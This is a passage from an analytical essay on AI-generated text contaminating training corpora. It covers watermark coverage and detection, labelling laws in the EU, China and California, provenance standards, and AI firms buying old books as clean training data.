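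*WaterJudge* (2024) suggests that models with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could use one agreed watermark. A single test would then cover all of them, but a leaked key would compromise the watermark in every model. An organisation such as Common Crawl could instead hold the keys in confidence, test each page it collects and publish only the results. People could still learn something about the detector by posting pages, but only as fast as the crawler returned. No such arrangement exists for text, and the firms would have to agree to it.

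### How partial coverage limits the cleaning

A trainer can remove only synthetic text that has a watermark, that it is able to test, and whose watermark is still detectable. If *s* is the original synthetic share, *c* is the part of the synthetic text with a watermark the trainer can test, and *d* is the part of those watermarks the test catches, the share left after cleaning is

*s*(1 − *cd*)/(1 − *scd*)

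This is the earlier formula for one firm's restraint, with *cd* in place of *k*. The table starts from a synthetic share of 25% and does not account for the few human pages that the test wrongly removes.

| Synthetic text with a testable watermark | Watermarks the test catches | Synthetic share left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 21.9% |
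| 100% | 17% | 21.7% |

If half of the synthetic text has no watermark, even a fairly good test leaves synthetic text at two thirds of its original share. The last row uses OpenAI's detection rate for edited passages. If everybody edited that heavily, watermarking all synthetic text would help about as little as watermarking a fifth of it.

For now, a firm that trains models can normally test only for its own watermark. If its tools wrote a tenth of the synthetic text and it catches and removes 95% of that, the synthetic share of its training data falls from 25% to 23.2%. Even this small drop benefits the firm, and it doesn't have to share the benefit with its competitors. Removing this text might also help more than removing the same amount of other synthetic text, because output from a model's own family is the most likely to repeat the model's existing errors. In the experiments on hidden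 traits, the effects were strongest between models with the same base.

Models with downloadable weights make full coverage unlikely, because whoever runs a model controls the program that adds the watermark during generation. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on models that people run themselves. The text that remains after cleaning would come disproportionately from these models and from firms that don't use watermarks. Like text that a detector misses, it could do more harm per page than a broad mixture if a few models wrote most of it.

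Watermarks also cannot identify synthetic pages published before watermarking began. Suppose a web of 1,000 pages contains 240 synthetic ones without watermarks, and then gains 200 new pages, half of them synthetic and all of those with perfect watermarks. Without cleaning, 28.3% of the 1,200 pages are synthetic. Removing every watermarked page lowers this to 21.8%. Watermarks that begin in 2026 can slow or stop the rise in the synthetic share, but a trainer needs another method to find synthetic pages from 2023 to 2025.

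Partial cleaning can still be worthwhile. If harm grows with the square of the synthetic share, cutting the share from 25% to 16.7% removes more than half the harm, provided the remaining text is typical.

A watermark test can also work alongside an ordinary detector. With the error rates used earlier for Open Pangram, a detector alone lowers the synthetic share from 25% to 8.9%. If a watermark test then finds 40% of the synthetic pages the detector missed, the share falls to about 5.5%. Developers of ordinary detectors also need to train them on known examples of what the newest models write for real users, and watermarked pages could supply these. A sample covering only half of the market would still be useful, although detectors trained on it might miss text from the other half.

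### Detecting what a model was trained on

A watermark can also reveal whether a model learned from watermarked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) calls the trace that such text leaves in the model "radioactivity". Suppose one developer's chatbot writes answers with the green-word watermark, and a second developer fine-tunes a model on them. After particular words, the answers contain green tokens more often than chance would predict, and the second model learns this preference. The first developer can then use its watermark key to check whether the second model also favours green tokens.

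The trace can be much weaker than a watermark and still be detected, because the tester can ask the model for as much text as necessary. If a model picks green tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%, the tester can't detect the bias in a page of 200 tokens. But in about 45,000 tokens, a bias of that size would arise by chance only about one time in 100,000, provided that the tester counts repeated phrases only once.

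The study appears as a chapter of *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). Its main result is that the test detected watermarked text with a *p*-value below 0.00001 when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Without a watermark, detection is difficult in the most realistic cases. A positive result shows only that watermarked text was in the training data, not whether the second developer copied the chatbot's answers deliberately or collected them from websites where users had posted them.

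A firm with a watermark key could test a competitor's finished model for traces of its own text, even though it can't inspect the training data. If many firms did so and published the results, outsiders would have a better idea of how much synthetic text gets through developers' filters.

The test may not be sensitive enough to detect web contamination. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), its power depends on the strength of the watermark, the watermarked share of the training data, the size of the model and the training method. The watermark's trace is easier to detect in models that fit the watermarked text more closely. Fine-tuning uses a small set of texts, whereas pretraining uses billions of documents, and only a percent or two of them may carry any one firm's detectable watermark. Later training may also weaken the trace.

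*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* applies the idea to test questions. Before releasing a benchmark, its publishers have a language model reword the questions with a watermark. If a developer later trains a model on the questions, the model will favour green tokens when predicting the next word in them. This would make it easier to tell whether a high score reflects ability or prior exposure to the test.

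In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues present SPECTRA, a method that helps owners of existing text detect whether a model was trained on it. A language model writes several paraphrases of a document, and a second model scores how likely each one is. The owner publishes the paraphrase whose score is closest to the original's, so that the change does not stand out. The researchers report reliable detection even when the marked text makes up less than 0.001% of a training corpus, or under 10 million tokens in a corpus of a trillion. A writer could use SPECTRA to check whether AI firms have trained on her work, but she would have to replace her own sentences with a model's, which would add to the synthetic text on the web.

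## Labelling laws and provenance standards in practice

In the earlier game among ten firms, a firm lost $2.5 million if it alone labelled its output. The threat of a fine can make labelling the better choice. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for breaking the EU's marking rule as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a euro is worth about a dollar, a firm facing a €15 million fine should comply if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above one in six. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a 1% chance is enough.

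Regulators may impose much less than the maximum. Marking also helps trainers only if the rule covers ordinary web text and trainers can read the mark. The rules in the EU, China and California treat text very differently.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden mark on text | Yes, usually a watermark | Yes, in file metadata | No |
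| Visible label on text | Only on matters of public interest, and only without human review | Yes, with some exceptions | No |

### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which offer AI systems under their own names, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, audio, images and video, and give people a way to detect it. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the package mostly postponed obligations, though it delayed the marking duty by only four months. By 6 December 2026, the duty covered both old and new systems.

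The duty does not cover standard editing or changes that leave a text's substance intact. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) put grammar correction and translation in this category, but not summaries or substantial rewrites, which need a mark. If the rabbit breeder has a chatbot translate her notes, the law requires no mark, although Claude's watermark would still appear in the translation.

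The guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and messages between machines. The stated reason is that the duty exists to help people recognise synthetic content, and people are not meant to read or act on this material. That makes less sense for training data, because developers train on a great deal of code, and the pipeline that Zhang and colleagues tested let through most of the faulty generated code.

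Deployers have a narrower duty. They must visibly disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The guidelines interpret this broadly, covering health and consumer safety as well as politics, but they exclude novels and most product descriptions. The pet-shop owner's article on keeping rabbits in winter probably falls outside the rule too. Text needs no label if someone has reviewed it, at least checking the facts, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

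Human review removes only the need for a visible label. A newspaper can publish an AI summary of a council meeting without a notice once an editor has checked it, but the chatbot's provider must still have marked the text. This difference could be useful to people training models, because a visible label would suggest that nobody had checked the page, and the theory of selection implies that unchecked text does more harm than text corrected against the facts.

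The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out the details for providers. Signing it is voluntary. It requires most content to carry both a watermark and signed metadata (information attached to the file). "Free-form" text, such as the words in a chat window, needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark, which exempts many product descriptions and short posts.

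The code sets no minimum detection rate. It calls for low error rates and resistance to paraphrasing, as far as current technology allows, and firms may test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. OpenAI's watermark might therefore comply even though moderate editing usually defeats it.

Firms may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, because weak watermarks can give misleading results. These experts include research institutions and civil society organisations, which get free access under the code with no limit on volume. Common Crawl and the Allen Institute for AI, both nonprofits, could try to qualify, but the code describes people checking particular pieces of content, not filtering billions of pages. A commercial developer would have a weaker case for access.

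The restriction is meant to be temporary. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to move to standard detectors that any third party can run. Detectors must also keep working on older marks after a firm replaces its marking system, which would help developers who train models on old web crawls.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that indicates which firm's detector to use. A signpost in ordinary text would reveal that the text came from an AI system, so someone training a model could discard the page without needing a secret key. But anyone who wanted to hide the text's origin would also know what to remove. Firms can choose another method, such as a service that passes each query to the right detector.

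### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require both visible and hidden labels. For text, the visible label can be a written notice in or beside the text. If a service lets users copy, download or export its output, the resulting files must also carry a visible label. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard sets out the labelling methods (Geopolitechs, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*), whereas the EU's code is voluntary.

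Pasted text loses the metadata but can keep a written notice. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that text copied from Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan includes a disclaimer. Caixin's summary of the rules ends with "AI generated, for reference only", which a crawler would collect with the rest of the page. A trainer could find pages like this with a simple text search, without a key or a detector.

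A notice is also easy to delete. The rules forbid tampering with labels, but someone who pastes generated text into a shop's website can leave out the notice at the end, and few people would realise. Users can also ask for output without a visible label. The service may provide it if its user agreement makes them responsible for labelling, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

China's rules also cover platforms, which must check uploaded files for hidden labels and add notices to content that is, or appears to be, synthetic. In the EU, a platform that only hosts other people's content has no such duty under the AI Act, though the Commission encourages it to preserve any marks. The Chinese approach doesn't depend entirely on the person who posts the text, but a platform that relies on a detector will sometimes label human writing as synthetic, and a trainer that discarded all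 labelled text would lose those pages.

### California

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to include hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to let users add a visible one. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment delayed it. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the first requirements took effect on 2 August.

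The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* includes systems that write text in its definition of generative AI, but its disclosure and detection duties do not apply to the text they produce. An earlier version would have required providers to offer a detection tool for text as well. The National Law Review attributes the final act to concern about deceptive deepfakes, which mainly involve images and sound.

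TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers are considering further changes. Extending the act to text could make a difference outside Europe, because OpenAI by default watermarks text only for users in the EU. An American shop owner's ChatGPT article currently reaches the web without a watermark.

### Signed records and copied text

A provenance record is information attached to a file about who or what made it and when. The best-known format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The EU's code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that no other technology meets the code's requirements for signed metadata. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) says Google is working to adopt C2PA alongside its SynthID watermark.

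To create a record, a program computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. It stores the hash with statements about the file, such as which AI system produced it, and signs them with a secret key. It then attaches the signed record to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If both checks succeed, the file is unchanged and the record came from the holder of the secret key. The signature does not prove the statements are true, because a person could sign a chatbot's article as their own work.

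A provenance record is stored with the file, so a pet-shop owner who copies an answer from a chat window into her website copies the text without the record. This is why the European Commission's code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text. A program can hide a record in the text as invisible characters, which often survive copying, but a routine text clean-up can remove them.

A web page is a file, so it could carry a signed record, but the code is ambiguous about web pages. It lists text inan HTML file, the usual format of a web page, as an example of text that can carry metadata, but lists text shown on a website as an example of text that can't. One plausible reading is that an AI website builder must sign the pages it generates, while a chatbot doesn't have to sign an answer that someone later pastes into a page.

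Web pages are also awkward to sign because they change often. A new advertisement or reader comment would invalidate a signature that covered the whole page, so the signature would have to cover only the article. Model trainers would need to check it before extracting the main text, since extraction usually discards the metadata. They could do this with Common Crawl's archives, which keep the raw pages.

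Some proposals for web pages rely on unsigned disclosures by site owners. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines, has a property for stating that a trained model produced a work. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2025 proposed a similar disclosure in the HTTP header, the information a server sends along with a page. Crawlers could read either one easily, but both depend on the owner's honesty, and an owner who expects search engines or readers to prefer human writing has a reason to leave the disclosure out.

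A more detailed record could help trainers decide what to keep. The human rights organisation WITNESS argued in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) that firms should have to record the tools, models and operations used, while protecting information about individuals. The final code leaves this detail optional. With this detail, a trainer could tell whether a chatbot had translated the breeder's observations or written an article from only a topic, whereas a plain "AI-generated" label would be the same for both pages.

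### Marking machine text or certifying human text

Marking machine text leaves most of the work to AI developers, who can add a watermark automatically, while certifying human text leaves it to writers, who did not cause the contamination. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, though they may use AI for minor tasks such as spell-checking. The effort may be worthwhile for a book that took a year to write, but hardly for a forum post.

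Certification is also hard to verify. A camera can sign a photograph as it is taken, but no device can observe where a sentence came from. Software can record someone typing, but the person might be retyping a chatbot's answer. If certified text fetched a higher price as training data, people would have more reason to certify synthetic text as human-written.

Suppose 25 of every 100 pages are synthetic, and writers certify 10% of the human pages. If people falsely certify 1% of the synthetic pages, 3.2% of all certified pages are synthetic. If they falsely certify 5%, the share rises to 14.3%. At 10%, the certificate no longer helps readers tell human pages from synthetic ones, because both are equally likely to have it.

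In this example, a missing certificate is very weak evidence that a page is synthetic. If 1% of synthetic pages are falsely certified, 26.8% of uncertified pages are synthetic, barely more than the 25% among all pages. A trainer that kept only certified pages would have a fairly clean corpus but would lose nine tenths of the human writing. Most of the lost writing would be by people who had never heard of the scheme or had no reason to join, such as the rabbit breeder.

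A missing watermark is more informative, but only if watermarking is widespread. Unmarked text may still have come from a chatbot the rule doesn't cover, lost its mark in editing, or be AI output that the law exempts.

Certified text could still be useful in small amounts. A trainer could use a carefully checked sample of new human writing to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human text as AI-generated, without relying on pages from before ChatGPT. The sample would have to include many kinds of writers, because book authors write differently from people who post advice about rabbits.

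### Whether firms comply and training data gets cleaner

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, or Wix, whose AI website builder featured in He and Govindan's tests. The law still applies to providers that have not signed if they offer their systems in the EU. They may also rely on marks that another firm's model adds.

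A firm that signs has only promised to act, so Anthropic's worldwide text watermark is better evidence that the mandate has changed what firms do. This is how a mandate should reduce free-riding, since Anthropic now provides a mark that could benefit trainers everywhere. OpenAI's EU-only default shows how a firm can limit its contribution to what the law requires.

Firms that follow the code must document their tests and show the results to regulators on request, but they need not publish them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the marks work. In the first days of China's new rules, Caixin reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and several platforms had introduced labels or detection tools. The report did not measure how often labels appear or how many survive copying.

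*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), an independent study of 50 widely used image generators, found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. The study was done before the EU's duty took effect, so its result is a baseline, not evidence of lawbreaking, and it may not apply to chatbots. A similar audit of text would need to test copied answers as well as the original output, because a label lost in copying can't help identify AI-generated text in a web crawl.

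There is no evidence yet that any of these rules has reduced contamination of training corpora, but the large web surveys could not have detected a reduction. The most recent estimate, from Visokay and colleagues, ends in August 2026, the month the EU's duty began. The surveys also count synthetic pages whether or not they are labelled, so a labelling rule could reduce contamination, which covers only unlabelled text, without changing that count.

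Protecting training data was not the stated purpose of these rules either. The European Commission's guidelines give the aim as reducing deception, manipulation and fraud and protecting trust in information. Their long list of beneficiaries includes researchers, search engines and rightsholders, but not AI developers. An official of China's regulator spoke of healthy AI development, citizens' rights and the public interest, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads a bureau at the same regulator, describes the labels as a way to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. Developers training models need much the same information, so the rules could still help them.

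Researchers could already test this for China, because visible labels on text are often written words. They could sample Chinese-language pages that Common Crawl collected before and after September 2025, run a detector on them, and count how many flagged pages contain an AI notice. Detectors miss many synthetic pages outside English, so the total would be unreliable. But a clear rise in the labelled share of flagged pages would be the first evidence that a labelling law had reached the text that trainers collect.

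## The market for text from before 2022

Text that someone printed or archived before chatbots were common needs no label or watermark, because its date is good evidence that a person wrote it. People who collect such text often compare it to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, and after the first nuclear weapons test in 1945, radioactive fallout in that air contaminated new steel. Builders of very sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from salvaged ships. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* reports that specially made stainless steel and titanium can now replace the older steel.

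In *Low-background Steel* (2025), John Graham-Cumming, a programmer and board member of the internet company Cloudflare, describes his online catalogue of sources from before the AI boom. The catalogue includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books and the Arctic Code Vault, a store of open-source code that GitHub put in a Norwegian mine in 2020.

The comparison with steel is misleading about supply. Melting down a ship uses up its steel, but anyone can copy the 2022 Wikipedia without leaving less for others. Old steel also works as well today as it did in 1950, while a text from 2022 doesn't cover the events of 2026.

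The wordfreq dataset, which records how often people use words in many languages, is going out of date. Its data runs to 2021, and its developer, Robyn Speer, announced in 2024 that there would be no more updates. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer explains that generated text had skewed the word counts, and that Twitter and Reddit had closed off or begun charging for conversations that used to be free. Speer also no longer wanted to do work that people could mistake for generative AI or that could benefit it.

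AI-generated text distorts word counts more directly than it damages language models. If chatbots use "delve" ten times as often as people do, and 24% of the text is synthetic, the word will appear more than three times as often as it does in human writing. The old wordfreq data is still a good record of usage up to 2021, but no archive from 2021 can show how people write now.

### Old crawls, private holdings and new human writing

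"Clean data" can mean old web crawls, private or printed holdings, or new text that someone has verified as human-written. Some of these are much scarcer than others.

Old web crawls are free. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) used DCLM-Pool, a public dataset of 240 trillion tokens containing the text of every Common Crawl collection from before 2023. The dates are also trustworthy. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that people can easily change a file's date stamp, but Common Crawl made its own record of when it captured each page.

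Private and printed holdings include company archives, e-mails, library books and a rabbit club's newsletters. Some are scarce because the owner won't share them, others because few copies exist. New human writing, by contrast, has to be written, and someone has to check that a person wrote it. A high price for a printed book therefore doesn't mean that old web text is scarce, or that a model trainer could pay to avoid contamination in text about current events.

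### Who is buying old books

In the summer of 2026, news sites around the world reported that AI companies were buying old books in bulk because the books contained no AI-generated text. Much of this coverage goes back to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, published on 21 July, which reported that ISBNdb, a book database company, was advertising a book-buying service for AI developers. ISBNdb promised that books printed before language models existed were "structurally guaranteed" to be free of contamination (also quoted by beSpacific).

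The article also quoted an anonymous bookseller whose sales had risen from about 20 books in a good week to hundreds. He suspected AI companies were behind the increase but had no clear evidence, and 404 Media had seen nothing connecting his sales to ISBNdb or any AI company.

ISBNdb offered to supply between 1,000 and 1 million books. According to 404 Media, the company withdrew the offer on 30 July, called it a test of market interest and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book. The next day, the Chinese news site TMTPost presented the same range as the size of actual orders (*AI公司，批量抢购旧书*). The largest number in many retellings thus comes from ISBNdb's withdrawn advertisement.

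There is much better evidence for two buyers. Court records show that Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the rest, according to *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026). The company called this Project Panama. According to TMTPost, the project began in early 2024 and cost tens of millions of dollars in a year, which suggests very roughly $10 a book.

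The other buyer is Amazon. In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for around 1,000 books through the marketplace Biblio and agreed to hide a tracking device in one of them. The device went to an Amazon site in Las Vegas (Willison, 2026). 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reports that employees there said all they do is receive books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

Most other buyers remain unidentified. Jessica DuPont, a bookseller in New York State, began receiving as many as 60 orders a day in March 2026 from customers with names such as "Green Parrot Project" and "Blue Finch Project". They mostly wanted obscure academic titles, according to *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* (Edwards, 2026). DuPont raised her prices by 10% and the orders kept coming. They stopped after two months. The buyers had paid roughly $47,500, of which DuPont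 received about $38,000 after the marketplace's 20% commission.

Similar code names appear in Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. The Bilanz article describes orders for dozens or hundreds of books on unrelated subjects, from buyers who never haggled. One Brooklyn dealer's revenue had roughly doubled in a year. The owner of Barter Books in England earned as much from one order as he usually does in a week, according to Gizmodo's *Used Booksellers Are Racking Up Huge Sales*.

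Some obscure books cost far more than Anthropic's average. In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, the bookseller Scott Brown describes selling four books for $439. One was a $150 first edition of a children's book, the cheapest copy on a large marketplace. He doesn't know for certain who bought them.

Stories of AI companies shredding the last copies of eighteenth-century books have much weaker support. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) finds almost no verifiable source for them. Anthropic says it does not buy or destroy rare or antiquarian books. Brown adds that the company's lawyers defined a book as a work with an ISBN, the identifying number that publishers began to use around 1970.

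### Lawful copies, edited prose or freedom from AI text

Even when the buyer is known, its motive is not clear from the purchase. A company might want old books because they are free of AI text, because it can use them legally, or because they contain edited prose and specialist knowledge that the web lacks.

The legal motive has strong support. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on purchased books did not breach US copyright law, as Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) recounts. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims in the same case that it had downloaded pirated books. Brown puts the number of books at 500,000, which makes the settlement $3,000 a book. He sold his four books for an average of about $110, less than 4% of that.

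The timing also partly fits. Brown writes that demand from AI companies outgrew the largest used-book sellers in the second half of 2025, shortly after the ruling. The ruling can explain why others followed Anthropic, but Anthropic had started Project Panama more than a year before it.

Before Anthropic bought printed books, one of its co-founders downloaded at least 5 million pirated books in 2021 and at least 2 million in 2022, according to TMTPost. Those files were as free of chatbot text as any printed copy. If that were all Anthropic wanted, it would have had little reason to pay for paper copies of books it already had. It evidently had another reason for buying them, although it is unclear how many titles were in both collections.

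The law also helps explain why buyers destroy the books. Alsup's ruling relied on each scan taking the place of a printed copy. "One replaced the other," he wrote, in a passage that 404 Media quotes. Destroying the books also saves money, since loose pages go through a scanner much faster than bound ones.

Buyers may also want books for their quality. ISBNdb's advertisement praised books as edited and authoritative, and many of the reported orders are for academic works. The web probably has little substantial text, by people or chatbots, on long-term oxygen treatment in Italy, the subject of one book the Brooklyn dealer sold.

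The best evidence that buyers want older books to avoid AI text is a request from the summer of 2026. An organisation called 2077AI asked several Dutch antiquarian booksellers to quote for a spreadsheet of 3,001 titles, to be shipped to China. Sataua reports that most were academic books from 2020 and 2021. A buyer who wanted the latest research would also have asked for books from 2024, so the dates may reflect a wish to avoid text written after ChatGPT's release. However, the list could have been one batch of a larger order sorted by year. The request didn't mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions.

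Other buyers do not seem to choose books by date. Brown's four books included works from 1975, 1981 and 2006. The anonymous bookseller's bulk customers took only books with ISBNs, although his older stock was just as free of AI text. FlowingData quotes a theory among booksellers that companies are working through the whole list of ISBNs. Buying by ISBN suggests that the buyers want broad coverage of books, but it doesn't rule out an interest in text free of AI writing, because ISBNs also make it easy to order from a list and avoid duplicates.

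Marketplaces have sales records that could settle whether buyers care about avoiding AI text. If they do, they should be less willing to buy a book from 2024 than a similar one from 2021. On the present evidence, buyers choose text mostly for its legality and content, and freedom from AI text is at most a bonus.

### Why licence prices do not reveal the value of purity

*Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025) argues that publishers may eventually earn more from their old archives than from anything else they own. A high licence fee for an archive would not prove this, because a single fee covers permission to use the text, its quality, a convenient format, protection from lawsuits and sometimes a promise not to sell to competitors.

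The available prices for books as training data show how much the legal terms matter. A manager at the publisher Packt told reporters that AI companies were offering about $10 a book for a permanent training licence, according to TMTPost. Anthropic's settlement cost it about $3,000 a book. Differences in how free the books were of AI-generated text can't explain a 300-fold gap.

Comparing the prices of old and new text from the same publisher would help, but age can raise or lower the price. If a journal charges the same for its 2021 and 2024 volumes, buyers may not care about AI text at all, or they may pay $20 extra for the 2021 volume because it is certain to be human-written and $20 less because it is out of date. We can't tell which from the prices alone.

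At the prices that Desai and colleagues list, a trainer could check ten page-length passages from a recent book for about 27 cents with a language model, or $3.76 with a commercial detector. A trainer worried only about AI text should therefore pay at most a few dollars more for an old book than for an equally good new one, unless the detector is likely to miss something important. That premium is far less than the $110 that Brown's customers paid.

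### How far an old archive goes

A model can still learn grammar, algebra and medieval history from an archive that ends in 2022. But the archive contains nothing about the EU's rules on marking AI-generated text or anything else from the past four years. A chatbot can look up recent facts on the web, but it is then relying on the contaminated pages its developer was trying to avoid.

Developers have so far preferred newer text to text guaranteed to be human-written. The crawls behind Olmo 3 run to December 2024, and the newest material in Motif 3's corpus is from March 2026. Both teams could have stopped at 2022 at no cost, but the FineWeb comparison gave them little reason to, because models trained on the latest crawls did well in it.

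A trainer can also combine old and new text. If 90% of a corpus comes from before ChatGPT and 10% from English pages crawled in August 2026, about a third of which are synthetic, the corpus is about 3.3% synthetic. In the theory of a fixed synthetic share, harm grows with the square of the share, so this mixture would do about a hundredth of the harm of the recent crawl alone. But the old text doesn't cover subjects that didn't exist in 2022, so about a third of the training text on those subjects would still be synthetic.

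An archive's size also limits its usefulness. If an archive is too small, a developer can train on it several times, but each pass improves the model less. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work by Muennighoff and others, who found diminishing returns after about four passes.

The next table applies that figure to the pre-2023 crawls. The last two columns give the size of model that four passes over the data could train, at 20 and at 600 tokens per parameter. The ratio of 20 is a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing. Developers often train on more tokens than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Mohri and colleagues use 600 in a projection, following the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

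| Version of the pre-2023 crawls | Tokens | Four passes | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Parameters at 600 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 240 trillion | 960 trillion | 48 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| After basic filters | 31 trillion | 125 trillion | 6.2 trillion | 210 billion |
| After strict quality filters | 3.8 trillion | 15 trillion | 760 billion | 25 billion |

The archive is therefore large enough for almost any model if the developer keeps everything, but rather small for a frontier model if the developer keeps only the best pages. Passes beyond the fourth still help for a while. Both filtered versions contain only English, and a developer working in Danish would run out much sooner.

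Mohri and colleagues tested whether developers need to filter so much. They took random samples of the pool, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and used them to train models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many passes. They measured how well each model predicted text from three other collections. On the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of five filtered versions.

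The unfiltered text needed more passes to overtake the version with basic filters when the sample was larger. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. With more than 100 passes, performance could get worse again.

Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. For now, most developers will keep filtering, so the lower rows of the table are more realistic. If the trend holds, though, the same free archive will become more useful as computing power grows.

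In another experiment, the researchers added pages with their words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters did better with this text than without it, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Synthetic text may still be harmful, because a large model can easily recognise a scrambled page and treat it differently from normal prose. Mohri and colleagues expect real damage from false text that looks just like good text, and a chatbot's confidently worded mistake about rabbit feed fits that description. They consider it unclear whether a growing share of AI-generated text will be harmful.

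### A right to uncontaminated data

Burden and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, argue that contamination could shut new companies out of the AI market. Companies that collected web data before 2022 have clean training sets, while a company starting now must collect from a web full of synthetic text that is difficult to remove. Established firms caused much of this contamination, and it would protect them from competition. A newcomer can raise money for chips and staff but may find no clean data for sale.

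Burden and colleagues doubt that existing law would help. Under EU competition law (Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union), a company seeking access to data must show that the holder dominates its market, is abusively keeping others from the data and has no good justification. Such cases take years, and the holder can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy. Germany added a rule on access to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues have yet to see it work in practice. They suggest that start-ups would rather join a large company's ecosystem than sue it.

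They therefore propose requiring holders of large uncontaminated datasets to share them with anyone who shows a need, at a price based on reasonable costs. If the data is sensitive, a newcomer could train on it without receiving a copy. A "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, would store whatever remains from before 2022 and keep adding text it can verify as human-written. Developers would pay royalties each time they used the collection, and some of the money would go to the main contributors. Access for non-commercial research would be cheaper or free.

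One objection is that new companies don't need a legal right to the old public web, because they can already download the same 240 trillion tokens as everyone else. A court would be unlikely to call a private copy of the 2021 web essential when a free one exists. Detectors have also improved since Burden and colleagues described them as not very effective, which makes newer crawls usable as well.

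Their argument is stronger for data that was never public. They point out that providers of e-mail, messaging and grammar-checking services hold huge amounts of human writing from before 2022, which newcomers can't get from Common Crawl. But forcing a provider to share people's old e-mails would raise much harder questions than sharing web pages, and privacy law may prevent even the provider from training on them. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that hackers could steal or deliberately contaminate data kept in a central store.

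A trustee might be most useful for new writing. Common Crawl already does much of what a trustee would do for old web pages, although relying on a single nonprofit is risky. Nobody does this for verified human text from 2026, and without a trustee, each developer that needs such text would have to pay separately to check that people wrote it.

### Closed archives and destroyed books

Website owners are making it harder to archive new pages. Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive from most of its site in August 2025, after finding that AI companies were taking its posts from the archive. The Guardian and The New York Times have also restricted the archive's access because they fear AI companies will take their articles in the same way.

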